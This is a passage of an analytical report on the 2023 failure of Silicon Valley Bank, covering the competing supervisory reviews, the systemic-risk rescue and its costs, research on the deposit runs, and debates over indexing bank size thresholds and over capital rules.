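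The inspector general's September 2023 review had the clearest legal mandate. The law required the office to determine why the failure had cost the insurance fund so much, assess the supervision and recommend changes. The review covered January 2018 to March 2023 and made seven recommendations, all of which the Board accepted.

The Federal Reserve asked Starling to account for the shortcomings that had kept supervisors from identifying or promptly addressing problems, and said that the review was "not about assigning blame". Starling's first findings came out in September 2026. Bowman described a second interim review in testimony that the Federal Reserve published on 30 November.

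| Review | Independence | Main evidence | Why supervisors did not force repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr review, April 2023 | Federal Reserve staff, under the official then in charge of supervision | Internal records, unattributed interviews | Looser rules and a changed stance raised the burden of proof |
| Government Accountability Office, April 2023 | Works for Congress | Preliminary review of the agencies' actions | Regulators did not escalate in time |
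| California's regulator, May 2023 | Reviewed its own work | Its own supervision of SVB | Regulators did not press a slow bank hard enough |
| Federal Reserve OIG, September 2023 | Inside the Federal Reserve, with its own legal mandate | Examination records, bank data, interviews | Supervision did not adapt to growth, handed SVB over badly and neglected interest rates |
| Starling, September 2026 | Outside firm that the Federal Reserve hired | Mostly the earlier reviews | Risk aversion and unclear authority |
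| Starling, November 2026 | Same firm | Includes how past supervision chiefs understood their authority | Authority divided between the Board and the Reserve Banks |

Nobody on this list thinks that supervision worked. Bowman said in October 2023, in another speech published by the BIS, that the reports overlapped but had "not reached entirely consistent conclusions". The reviewers mainly disagree about why staff were slow. This matters politically because only one of the two explanations implicates the 2018 law and 2019 rules.

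### Barr's explanation

Barr's reviewers argue that the tailoring era changed how examiners behaved as well as what banks had to do. They found that the policy changes had impeded supervision by "reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory approach" (quoted in Banking Exchange, *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*).

In 2018 the Board issued a statement, known as "guidance on guidance", stressing that supervisory guidance is not law, and in April 2021 it made this principle a rule. The principle was old and hard to object to, since a bank should be able to tell a legal duty from an examiner's advice. But many of SVB's failings were failures to follow guidance, so examiners who expected to have to defend every criticism had a reason to collect more evidence before criticizing the bank.

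Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher burden of proof and show due process. As a result, they said, they spent longer gathering support for findings and sometimes took no action. In 2021, for example, supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped it because they believed policymakers would not pursue it.

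This explanation relies heavily on what supervisory staff remembered after the bank failed, when they had an obvious reason to say that their superiors had discouraged them. The Federal Reserve's reviewers found "no formal or specific policy" behind the shift and said it was hard to judge how much the shift affected SVB. The abandoned memorandum is better evidence than the interviews, but it concerned technology, which did not cause the bank's failure.

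### Starling's explanation

Starling puts the decisive period later, saying that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022, twelve months before the failure. The urgent governance findings came more than two months later, about nine months before the collapse. The Tribune and EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) both report that Bowman gave the date as March 2022.

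The firm attributes the delay to a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", meaning that supervisors were reluctant to risk being wrong. According to NBC Palm Springs, some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Their incentives favored waiting, since an examiner who forces a profitable bank to sell bonds at a loss has to answer for that loss, but shares any blame for waiting for another examination with everyone who agreed to wait.

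Unclear authority made it easier for supervisors to wait. A Reserve Bank is technically responsible for a large bank's ratings, but in practice it agrees on them with Board staff, and a national committee also discusses them. SVB's August 2022 downgrade involved all three groups. Some of the Board staff who took part in such decisions also graded the Reserve Banks' work, so they were poorly placed to evaluate decisions they had helped make. They rated San Francisco's large-bank program "strong" for 2022 and praised the "superior ability" of the SVB team.

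Starling said in September that supervisors did not take prompt and decisive action. Its November findings, as EconoTimes reports them, partly correct this by saying that supervisors took substantial action that failed to resolve the vulnerabilities. The later wording fits the 31 open findings better. Starling also asked how the people who had run supervision understood the job. Three of the four described the vice chair's authority as "executive", roughly the power to give orders, and one described it as "federated", roughly a power shared across the system. Such disagreement at the top would have made it hard for an examiner in San Francisco to know who was in charge.

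### How far the two explanations conflict

Starling found that no directive from Randal Quarles, vice chair for supervision until October 2021, had caused the delays. This conflicts less with Barr's review than it appears to, because his reviewers had not found a directive either. They described a change in expectations that spread through conversations and observed behavior, which could have happened without an order.

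Barr's reviewers also knew that the culture was old. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that they quote an outside review that the New York Fed commissioned after the 2008 crisis. That review criticized "excessive risk aversion and deference from supervisors, particularly during profitable periods" and delays caused by a consensus-driven culture. This strongly supports Starling's claim that the problem predates tailoring. Barr's staff witnesses said the changes of 2018 to 2021 made the problem worse, and the earlier review doesn't settle whether they were right.

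There is sharper disagreement about whether tailoring contributed to the supervisory delays. Starling concluded that the 2018 framework did not cause them. NBC Palm Springs points out that Quarles had left before the vulnerabilities became most apparent, which seems to support that conclusion. But this argument depends largely on measuring the delay from March 2022. The six liquidity findings date from November 2021, and the examination behind them began in August, while Quarles was still in office. The new team also hesitated because of an old, generous management rating from the regional program, where the higher 2018 threshold had kept SVB for at least three extra years. Tailoring therefore seems likely to have caused at least some of the delay.

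Starling's argument is stronger for the period from March 2022 on. By then a large-bank team was in place, though still incomplete. Quarles had left, and Barr himself took over supervision in July 2022. The team still took until August to finish the downgrade, and it had no enforcement action in force by March 2023. Tailoring helps to explain why supervisors started late, but their habits and divided authority better explain why they stayed slow.

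The inspector general's findings support parts of both Barr's and Bowman's accounts. The Federal Reserve OIG gives four reasons why regional supervision did not adapt to SVB's growth: the revised framework after the 2018 law and 2019 rule, too few examiners and hours, too little experience with large and complex banks, and the pause in examinations during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also blames the poor handover partly on worries about applying the stricter standards too soon. These findings are closer to Barr's account. But the OIG also criticizes examiners for concentrating on process, which is close to Bowman's view. Starling Insights, a publication of the firm that she hired, quotes her as saying that the old approach led examiners to "overlook or downplay" severe interest-rate and liquidity risks.

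Staffing gets too little attention in the dispute. From 2016 to 2022 the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41 percent. Some of that growth was inflation, and the time needed to examine a dollar of assets varies. But thin staffing would help explain why one regional examiner had to cover three subjects at a bank as unusual as SVB.

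### Waiting for losses

In their paper on the failure of SVB's oversight, Eric Rosengren and Pedro Comati argue more broadly that American supervisors react to losses when they arrive but do little about risks when banks take them. SVB took its risks in 2020 and 2021, when it was using uninsured deposits to buy long-term bonds and earning record profits.

The ratings record supports them. Examiners kept SVB's satisfactory management rating in May 2021 because the risks had produced no visible harm, which Barr's reviewers called "a backward-looking perspective". In August 2022 examiners again treated good financial performance as a reason to think SVB safe. Even Starling's date of March 2022 is the month the benchmark rate began to rise. A supervisor who acted on risks would have had enough evidence at least six months earlier, when SVB already had concentrated funding and long-dated bonds.

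The rival explanations are compatible. A loss is the easiest evidence to defend, so a higher burden of proof and a fear of being wrong both push examiners to wait for losses, whichever came first. Acting earlier is difficult because many banks that look risky never get into trouble. Had rates stayed low for another five years, an order to shorten SVB's bonds in 2021 would have cost the bank income and looked like a mistake. Supervisors who act on risks have to accept that some of their orders will prove unnecessary, and their superiors have to defend them when that happens.

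### Doubts about the reviewers

Bowman criticized the Barr review within two months of its publication. In a speech that the Federal Reserve (2023) posted in June, she called it "the product of one Board Member", although it had appeared as a report of the whole Board. Other members could not contribute to it or review it beforehand. She also objected to its speed, narrow scope and reliance on a few unattributed interviews.

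These complaints about procedure are fair. Barr was also judging a period that included his own first eight months in charge, and blaming his predecessor's policies suited him. But he published much that outsiders can check, including the date and subject of every open finding and passages from confidential letters to the bank. Those documents are enough to support most of the case against the supervisors, though the claim that the culture changed depends on the interviews.

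Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has led the objections to Starling. A letter to Bowman dated 3 June 2026 says that the firm appears to be "deeply connected" to Quarles, calls him the architect of the 2019 rules, and notes that Bowman voted for them (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). According to Winokur (2026), Quarles did chair Starling's study *Supervisors on Supervision*, published in April 2026, and signed its opening letter with the firm's founder, Stephen Scott. A second letter, sent to the inspector general and dated 14 July, questions whether a new review is government waste. It adds that Starling had reportedly asked for two extensions and was trying to renegotiate its contract (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). When the first findings appeared, Warren said they seemed to "rewrite history".

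Starling's tie to Quarles matters most for its conclusion that his directives and the 2018 framework were not to blame. That conclusion needed to come from an investigator with no connection to him, and the person who commissioned the investigation had voted for the rules in question. The tie does not make Starling wrong, and its findings about divided authority do not particularly help him.

Starling has also struggled to hear from both sides. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that several of SVB's independent directors had spoken to Scott, while several former Federal Reserve employees had refused. Bowman complained in June that some Federal Reserve officials were refusing to comply, according to The Capitol Forum's *Financials Friday* (2026). Former directors of a failed bank have good reason to stress how much supervisors knew.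 This imbalance matters less for the September findings, because Campbell describes that installment as mainly an assessment of earlier government reviews. Starling's first disagreement with Barr was therefore largely about how to read the same record.

### The reorganization of supervision

Bowman is already restructuring supervision based on these findings. She described her plans in an October speech (Bowman 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervisory modernization*) and again in her November testimony. The restructuring changes who leads supervision, so that the people accountable for decisions also have the authority to make them. It is also meant to make examinations more consistent, improve work with state regulators and shorten delays over safety concerns. Separately, examiners can now report unresolved concerns directly to senior officials each month.

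Monthly reports would have repeatedly put SVB's November 2021 liquidity findings in front of senior officials. They would have helped less with governance, because senior people already knew of the problem and had agreed on the mild grade. They would not have helped with interest rate risk before November 2022, because there was no finding to report until then. Clearer authority is the more promising change, because it would have made one person answerable for waiving the 2021 rating.

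Bowman also wants examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Starling Insights' *US Fed's Bowman Testifies on Supervisory and Regulatory Priorities* (2026) summarizes her testimony to Congress that a review of outstanding findings showed many concerned "procedural or documentation deficiencies". SVB's long list of technology findings supports her view, but several of the most important findings also looked procedural. An examiner told to drop minor matters might well have dropped the one on "deposit segmentation", which concerned how SVB grouped its depositors. A bank that groups them badly cannot estimate how many will leave together.

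Starling's two sets of findings are interim, and its final report is still due. The Federal Reserve commissioned a review of all the 2023 bank failures, but the findings Bowman has described so far concern SVB. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Jones Walker's *Oversight Is Coming* (2026) predicts that Warren will chair the Senate Banking Committee. She could then call hearings on the final report and on how Bowman chose Starling.

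## How a mid-sized bank's failure became a systemic emergency

The 2018 law and the 2019 rules rested on a prediction that a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets could fail without endangering the rest of the financial system. If one failed, the FDIC would close it, pay its insured depositors and sell its assets, and uninsured depositors and investors would bear any remaining loss. SVB was the first serious test of this plan, and officials abandoned it two days after the bank closed.

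### The rescue

The FDIC normally has to close a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so it usually can't pay uninsured depositors more than their share of what the bank's assets bring in. The systemic risk exception lifts this limit when following it would endanger the financial system. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommend the exception, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the President, according to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), a rule on recovering the cost of using the exception. On Sunday, 12 March 2023, the Secretary invoked it for SVB and Signature Bank.

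Signature was a New York bank with about $110 billion in assets, near the bottom of the $100–250 billion range. Its depositors made 1,600 withdrawals totaling $18.6 billion, an average of $11.6 million each. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) takes these figures from the New York regulator's review.

The Federal Reserve also used an emergency power to create the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks against their bonds at face value. A bank holding the ten-year bond from the earlier example, with a face value of $1,000 and a market price of $797, could borrow $1,000 against it, while the discount window would lend no more than the market price. Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, pointed out in a talk for ABFER, an Asian finance research network, that such loans reduce the short-term risk of a run but leave the losses in place and encourage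 banks to take similar risks again. By 15 March, within the program's first week, banks had borrowed only $12 billion from it, compared with $153 billion from the discount window.

First Republic, a San Francisco bank with about $213 billion in assets at the end of 2022, survived that weekend but kept losing deposits, even after eleven large banks placed $30 billion with it. California's regulator closed it on 1 May, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day. JPMorgan took over all the deposits, so uninsured customers lost nothing and the government did not need to use the exception again, but the sale enlarged what was already the country's biggest bank.

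### What it cost

In March 2024 the FDIC estimated the total loss on SVB and Signature at $22.5 billion, of which $19.2 billion came from protecting uninsured depositors. By 30 September 2025 it had cut its estimate of the loss from protecting uninsured depositors to $16.7 billion.

The law requires banks to repay the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. The FDIC billed 114 banking groups over eight quarters, charging each a total of about 0.265 percent of its uninsured deposits above $5 billion. A group with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would therefore pay roughly $265 million. The industry had paid $14.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* (Gentry, 2025).

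The largest open question is a claim by SVB's former parent company, SVB Financial, for $1.71 billion that it had on deposit at the bank. The FDIC's cost estimate assumes that the agency will lose this money. On 28 August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the FDIC could keep it, finding that SVB Financial's managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*). If the ruling stands, the cost of protecting uninsured depositors would fall to about $15 billion, and the FDIC would credit any overpayment against banks' regular premiums. The final figure won't be known until the FDIC finishes winding up both banks.

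First Republic's cost is harder to isolate, though the FDIC estimated it at about $13 billion on the day of the sale. The FDIC charged its insurance fund $41.0 billion for expected losses in 2023, when all three banks failed. It reversed $5.7 billion of the fund's loss provisions over the next two years, mostly because its loss estimates for SVB and Signature had fallen, leaving a net charge of about $35 billion. The fund's balance fell by only $6.4 billion in 2023, largely because the FDIC immediately counted the money it expected to collect from banks.

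### How trouble could spread from SVB

A failing bank can bring down others by not repaying what it owes them, but the main danger in March 2023 was that the trouble could spread in other ways.

Depositors may treat one bank's failure as evidence about similar banks. Someone with $20 million at a regional bank cannot inspect its bonds. When she learns on Friday that a bank with many uninsured deposits and long-term bonds has collapsed, she wonders whether hers is in the same position, even though it may be sound.

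Other banks may also have suffered the same kind of loss from rising interest rates, independently of SVB. If so, SVB's failure revealed a weakness they already had.

Finally, banks may share customers. If a technology firm or an investment fund keeps money at two banks, trouble at one can lead it to empty its account at the other. Signature served cryptocurrency firms, as did Silvergate, a smaller California bank that announced its liquidation on 8 March. First Republic had many wealthy clients in the same region as SVB.

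Better information or a guarantee can calm depositors who wrongly believe their bank has lost its capital, but a bank that has actually lost it needs new capital.

### Which banks a run could have broken

*Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of the shared losses, appeared on 13 March, while the runs were still going on. It took the maturities of loans and bonds that every insured bank had reported in early 2022 and applied the price falls of traded funds with similar maturities over the following year. By this method, the banking system's assets were worth about $2.2 trillion less than the banks' books showed, a gap equal to 96 percent of all the capital banks had held before rates rose. The average bank's assets had lost about 10 percent of their value.

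About 500 banks had lost a larger share of their assets than SVB had, but only 1 percent of banks relied more on uninsured money.

Jiang and her co-authors explain why that reliance matters even when a bank can sell its bonds at once for a fair price. In their example, a bank has $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in bonds that pay 3 percent forever. It owes $90 billion to depositors, who also receive 3 percent, so its equity is $10 billion. When the market rate rises to 4 percent, the value of the bonds falls to $67.5 billion. But the bank still pays depositors 3 percent for money that would now cost 4 percent elsewhere. At the new rate, its future payments to depositors are also worth $67.5 billion, so its equity is still $10 billion.

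This works only while the depositors stay. The bank must pay out a full dollar for each dollar withdrawn, although it had in effect been counting that dollar as a debt of 75 cents. Each $1 billion of withdrawals costs the owners $250 million, so withdrawals of $40 billion use up their whole $10 billion. If $80 billion of the deposits are uninsured, the bank survives as long as no more than half of that money leaves. Each uninsured depositor is then right to do what she expects most of the others to do, whether that is staying or withdrawing.

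To apply this to real banks, the researchers asked what each bank would have left if some share of its uninsured depositors withdrew all their money. They counted a bank as exposed if its remaining assets, at market prices, could not cover its insured deposits. Before rates rose, no bank would have failed this test even if all its uninsured depositors had left, but a year later many would have failed it.

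| Share of uninsured deposits withdrawn | Banks exposed | Their combined assets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 66 | $210 billion |
| 30 percent | 106 | $250 billion |
| 50 percent | 186 | $300 billion |
| 100 percent | 1,619 | $4.9 trillion |

The last row is quoted most often but deserves the least weight, because it assumes that every uninsured depositor in the country withdraws their money. The method also ignores hedges and assumes that mortgages run for their full contractual term, though many borrowers repay early. Ignoring hedges makes little difference, because interest rate swaps covered only about 6 percent of bank assets. The mortgage assumption matters more, and a more cautious version of the calculation lowers the total loss to somewhat over $1 trillion, still about half of the banking system's capital.

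Jiang and colleagues say that they cannot estimate how likely a run on any of these banks was, and that only a few had failed by early 2024. But the failures were large. In slides on the same research, Matvos and colleagues put the combined assets of SVB, Signature and First Republic at $532 billion, more than those of the 25 banks that failed in 2008.

### Which banks depositors ran from

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond, used confidential records of every payment on Fedwire, a payment system run by the Federal Reserve, to track how depositors moved their money. A depositor who moves a large sum out of a bank nearly always wires it to another bank, and most such wires pass through Fedwire. The economists studied the 663 banks that sent at least 30 payments a day.

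Large outflows are normal at some banks, so they measured each bank against its own history:

z = (net payments received that day − the bank's daily average) ÷ the standard deviation of its daily net payments

The economists calculated the average and standard deviation from the year before March 2023. They counted a bank as having a run if its score fell below −5 on any day from 9 to 14 March. Fewer than 0.2 percent of daily scores had been that low in the previous year, and they removed any bank that had ever had such a score. They also left out payments to and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders to banks, because a large loan arriving on the same day could hide a run.

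Twenty-two banks met the definition, five on Friday, 10 March, and 19 on Monday, 13 March, with some meeting it on both days. The dollar value of the payments these banks sent roughly tripled, while the number of payments rose by only about 20 percent, so a few large depositors accounted for the runs. The economists found almost nothing unusual in the system that handles most small transfers.

The results by size bear directly on the tiers. The paper gives percentages, from which the number of banks in each group follows.

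| Total assets | Banks studied | Banks with a run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $250 billion | 14 | 0 | 0 percent |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | 20 | 3 | 15 percent |
| Less than $100 billion | 590 | 19 | 3.2 percent |

Mid-sized banks were nearly five times as likely to suffer a run as smaller ones, but only three of them did, which is too few to establish much. The paper doesn't name the three, but they are probably SVB, Signature and First Republic, which were all of this size. If so, no other mid-sized bank suffered a run by this measure.

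Most of the money went to the largest banks. On Friday, payments from the troubled banks to banks with more than $250 billion in assets rose more than sixfold, while payments to banks with less than $100 billion rose by 90 percent. By Monday the largest banks, which had seen where the money was coming from, were sending about 30 percent less than usual to the troubled banks. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that some of the money left the banking system altogether.

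The study strongly supports the idea that depositors drew conclusions from public news. Friday's outflows came mostly after the FDIC had announced SVB's failure. About 7.5 percent of publicly traded banks suffered runs, compared with 1 percent of private banks, and controlling for other differences hardly narrowed the gap. Many depositors can see a falling share price at once. But share prices are a poor measure of the runs themselves. Only nine of the 30 banks whose shares lost more than a fifth of their value suffered a run, so studies based on share prices, such as Cookson et al.'s work on Twitter, probably overstate how far the runs spread.

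Shared losses had a less direct effect. Banks with more uninsured deposits, concentrated in fewer accounts, were more likely to suffer runs, but unrealized losses on held-to-maturity bonds did not by themselves predict runs. Of the 602 banks without a run, 37 were among the worst tenth on at least two of four measures of weakness: cash, capital, uninsured deposits and bond losses. The shared losses seem to have made runs possible at many banks, and public attention then helped determine which banks had them. The records don't show which customer sent a payment, so they can't be used to test whether shared clients spread the trouble from one bank to another.

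### How the surviving banks got through

According to Liberty Street Economics (2024), a New York Fed blog on the same research, the outflows stopped on 14 March as quickly as they had started. It is not clear what stopped them. The Sunday rescue did not do so immediately, since 19 of the 22 banks suffered runs on the Monday after it. Withdrawals continued throughout that day, which rules out a backlog of orders placed over the weekend. The guarantee covered only SVB and Signature, so depositors elsewhere had to guess whether their banks would get the same treatment.

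The banks that survived runs covered the withdrawals by borrowing, not by selling bonds as SVB had. Among those that file weekly balance sheets, the typical bank with a run lost deposits equal to 4 percent of its assets and increased its borrowing by 4.5 percent. Almost all borrowed first from the Federal Home Loan Banks, and a few also borrowed heavily from the discount window, sometimes a third of their assets or more. By the end of June, the banks with runs had on average replaced the lost deposits, but they were paying about 0.4 percentage points more for deposits than other banks.

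In practice, then, ready access to loans mattered more than the stock of liquid assets that the liquidity coverage ratio measures.

### Ten similar banks and one large one

Size thresholds apply to each bank separately, so they can miss a risk that many banks share. Suppose one bank has $1 trillion in assets, $920 billion of deposits and $80 billion of equity. Ten others each have $100 billion in assets, $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of equity. All eleven hold the same kinds of bonds. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that interest rates jump and the bonds lose 10 percent of their value.

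If that happens, the large bank has $900 billion of assets and owes depositors $920 billion, a shortfall of $20 billion. Each of the ten smaller banks is short $2 billion, so together they are also short $20 billion, on the same day and for the same reason. Yet the 2019 rules would put the large bank in at least Category II and each smaller bank in Category IV, provided none of the smaller banks exceeded the limits for the other measures.

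Now suppose the ten smaller banks have unrelated businesses, and each has a separate 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. The same number fail on average, one every two years, but three or more would fail together in only about 1.2 percent of years, and all ten would almost never fail together. The tiers suit these banks well because healthy banks can buy one or two failed ones, and the public hardly notices.

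*Too many to fail*, a Bank of England paper by Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), shows why this difference affects the government's choices. In their model, other banks run a failed bank's business better than outside investors can. When one bank fails, a surviving bank buys it and no value is lost. When many fail, the survivors cannot afford them all, and selling the rest to outsiders would lose so much value that a rescue costs less. A regulator who sincerely promises never to rescue small banks may therefore still rescue them when enough fail at once.

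Banks that expect a rescue when many fail together have a reason to take the same risks as each other. This incentive is strongest for small banks. A large bank does better by taking different risks, since it can buy a small rival that fails, and it is likely to be rescued even if it fails alone. A small bank cannot afford to buy a large one, so it gains little from surviving alone and may be rescued if both fail. As evidence, Acharya and Yorulmazer cite an older study of American lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones.

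Banks share such risks through commercial property as well as interest rates. In *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) estimated that by 2024 losses on offices and other commercial buildings could expose anywhere from dozens to more than 300 smaller regional banks to runs. A bank can add to this shared risk by lending more to the same kind of borrower as its neighbors, but that would not push it over a size threshold.

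### Whether the system was really in danger

Defenders of tailoring argue that the runs came from uninsured deposits and an unusually fast rise in rates, neither of which the 2018 law created. If the payment study's count is right, 17 of the 20 mid-sized banks it covered had no run. Ordinary depositors stayed calm, and most of the banks that did suffer runs survived on loans from existing lenders. Officials had a single weekend to decide, and they knew the public would blame them far more for a panic than for an unnecessary rescue. These defenders therefore see calling SVB's failure systemic as a legal decision made under pressure, not a measure of how dangerous the failure was.

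The likely losses of SVB's own customers lend this some support. After Thursday's withdrawals, about $115 billion of uninsured deposits remained at the bank. Even if those depositors had borne the whole $19.2 billion that the FDIC later attributed to protecting uninsured depositors at both banks, they would have lost about 17 cents on the dollar. That loss would have been serious but probably not ruinous for most firms, although they also faced an unknown wait for money they needed for wages.

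However, the calm came after the government had intervened. Nineteen banks suffered runs on a day when depositors already knew that the government had protected all deposits at SVB. If they had learned instead that SVB's large depositors would lose money, more of them would surely have moved their deposits. The economists could not rule out that slower runs by ordinary customers would have followed. Nobody can know how much worse the crisis would have become without the intervention, but the officials' fear was reasonable.

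Even if officials were too cautious when they rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, that supports the size tiers less than it seems to. The tiers were based on the premise that the government could let a bank of this size fail in the ordinary way. If officials will always rescue its depositors in a panic, whether or not they need to, that premise is wrong in practice, and other banks will pay for the rescue. Acharya and Yorulmazer's model leads to much the same conclusion, because it doesn't matter in the model whether the regulator meant its promise to let banks fail.

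### Whether the tiers caused the shared risk

The size tiers probably did not cause the shared losses. Showing that they did would require evidence that banks between $100 billion and $250 billion bought more long bonds or took more uninsured deposits after 2018, compared with banks whose rules had not changed. Neither of the main studies makes this comparison. Losses were somewhat smaller at the giant global banks, at 7.4 percent of assets against about 10 percent at other large banks, but those groups differ in many ways besides their rules. No banks above $250 billion suffered runs, but Cipriani and his co-authors think this is consistent both with stricter regulation and with a belief that the government would never let such banks fail.

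Most of the exposed banks were also far too small to be affected by the changes to the enhanced standards. The old threshold for those standards was $50 billion in assets, and half of the 1,619 banks in the most extreme scenario had $300 million or less.

The spread of the crisis to Signature and First Republic is hard to blame on the 2018 law. Neither bank had a holding company, so most of the enhanced standards had never applied to them. The law did end the requirement that they run their own stress tests, but those tests need not have included a sharp rise in interest rates. Their failures fit a different criticism of size-tiered rules, which is that regulators, both before and after the law, focused on individually dangerous banks and paid little attention to positions that many banks held at once.

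The size tiers did contribute to the emergency through their effect on SVB. SVB's failure set off Friday's runs on other banks, so a rule that had made SVB stronger, or made its failure slower and more orderly, would have helped those banks too. How much the tiers contributed depends on how much the old rules would have changed SVB.

Regulators could have calculated the shared losses at any point in 2022, for every bank on either side of the threshold, without creating new tiers. Jiang and her co-authors found these losses by combining the prices of traded funds with reports that banks had already filed, and supervisors had more detailed data.

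## How size thresholds are changed after they are set

The 2018 law and 2019 rules were based on the assumption that a bank of SVB's size could fail without a rescue. After that assumption proved wrong, regulators tried to extend stricter rules to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. Three years later, the Federal Reserve was working on a plan to raise its thresholds, on the grounds that economic growth had made them too low.

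### How a fixed threshold tightens

A threshold fixed in dollars covers more banks as prices and output rise. A bank that had $80 billion in assets in 2018 and has since grown at the same rate as the American economy would have passed $100 billion in 2022, which would have moved it into Category IV. It would have about $125 billion in 2026, but its share of the economy would be the same as in 2018.

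Indexing corrects for this by raising the threshold in line with some measure of growth. The usual candidate is nominal gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year at that year's prices:

Indexed threshold = original threshold × (GDP now ÷ GDP when the threshold was set)

According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, US nominal GDP was about $15.05 trillion in 2010, $20.66 trillion in 2018 and $26.0 trillion in 2022. It was about $30.8 trillion in 2025. The last column below is an estimate because it assumes that GDP will grow 5 percent in 2026, to about $32.3 trillion.

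| Threshold and starting year | Indexed to 2018 | Indexed to 2022 | Indexed to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, 2010 | $69 billion | $86 billion | $107 billion |
| $100 billion, 2018 | $100 billion | $126 billion | $156 billion |
| $250 billion, 2018 | $250 billion | $315 billion | $391 billion |

Congress could therefore have raised the $50 billion threshold to about $69 billion in 2018 to match economic growth, leaving it as strict as it had been in 2010. (Adjusting only for consumer prices would have raised it to about $58 billion.) Instead, Congress set the threshold for automatic coverage at $250 billion, 3.6 times as high. If the economy had kept growing at its 2010 to 2018 rate of about 4 percent a year, it would not have been large enough to justify $250 billion until around 2050. Even the $100 billion floor, below which the law ended nearly all the enhanced standards, was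 46 percent above the growth-adjusted threshold. Congress had decided to regulate fewer banks strictly, and economic growth explains only a small part of the change.

The adjusted threshold also depends heavily on the starting year. If the 2010 threshold had grown with the economy, it would be about $107 billion in 2026, close to the $100 billion at which Category IV begins today. Starting from $100 billion in 2018 gives $156 billion. Today's threshold could therefore seem nearly right to someone who thinks Congress chose well in 2010 and badly out of date to someone who prefers the 2018 law.

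Indexing to GDP also assumes that a bank of a given size relative to GDP stays equally dangerous over time. This is doubtful, because SVB lost deposits more than 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual did in 2008. If runs have become faster, the right threshold may have risen more slowly than GDP, or even fallen.

### SVB under an indexed threshold

SVB had $211 billion in assets at the end of 2021, well above an indexed $100 billion threshold, even at the threshold's 2026 value. Indexing would have raised the threshold to about $115 billion in 2021, which would mainly have delayed SVB's entry into the tier. At SVB's growth rate, the delay would have been about three months. If regulators had updated the 2018 figure only every five years, the first change would have come in 2023, too late to affect SVB's entry.

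A threshold of $156 billion would have done more harm. SVB's four-quarter average passed that level in the last quarter of 2021, about six months after it actually entered Category IV. The liquidity rules took effect about a year after entry. On the same timetable, SVB would have had to start internal liquidity stress tests in about January 2023 instead of July 2022, leaving two months before the bank run.

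Indexing the original $50 billion threshold would have worked better than the change Congress made. It would have exempted SVB in 2018, when the bank had just over $50 billion in assets, but SVB would have crossed the indexed threshold by the middle of 2020, a year before it entered Category IV.

Regulators could also index the thresholds for the other measures. The reduced liquidity coverage ratio is triggered by $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding. If that threshold had been indexed from 2018, it would have been about $63 billion in 2022. SVB had only just reached $50 billion, so it would not have been due to meet the ratio in October 2023.

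### The failed attempt to tighten the rules

In July 2023, four months after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies proposed new capital rules for all banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The proposal would have implemented the "Basel III endgame", the last part of an international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis. It would also have ended the opt-out that let SVB leave losses on available-for-sale bonds out of its regulatory capital. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that the agencies estimated the proposal would raise the main capital requirement of the affected bank holding companies by 16 percent.

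A second proposal, in August, would have required banks above $100 billion to issue a minimum amount of long-term debt. Holders of this debt cannot demand their money back early, and they take losses before depositors do. Under the main formula, the minimum was the larger of 6 percent of risk-weighted assets and 3.5 percent of average total assets. For SVB the second figure was larger, at about $7.3 billion. That much debt would have covered a little under half of the $16.1 billion that the FDIC expected to lose on the bank. Depositors would have had less reason to run, though those above the insurance limit would still have had some.

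Banks fought the capital proposal hard. It stalled after they and others raised concerns about the economic effects of higher requirements, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman outlines proposed bank capital rules* (2026). Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican (not Michael Barr), later called it a failed effort that people on both sides of politics had criticized, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). He also argued that American banks already had to hold more capital than other countries' standards require.

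In September 2024, Michael Barr outlined a weaker version of the proposal that would raise capital requirements for the giant global banks by 9 percent and spare banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets most of the changes. Those smaller banks would still have had to count unrealized losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital. The agencies had adopted neither this version nor the long-term debt rule when Barr stepped down as vice chair for supervision in February 2025, and the debt rule does not appear to have taken effect since.

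The regulators made their task harder by putting so much into one package. Counting bond losses addressed a specific problem that had just occurred at SVB. Most of the other changes concerned how banks measure risks from lending, trading and operations, which had little to do with the failure. Barr kept the bond-loss change when he gave up most of the others, but it was still part of a capital package that never became final.

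### From higher capital to lower capital

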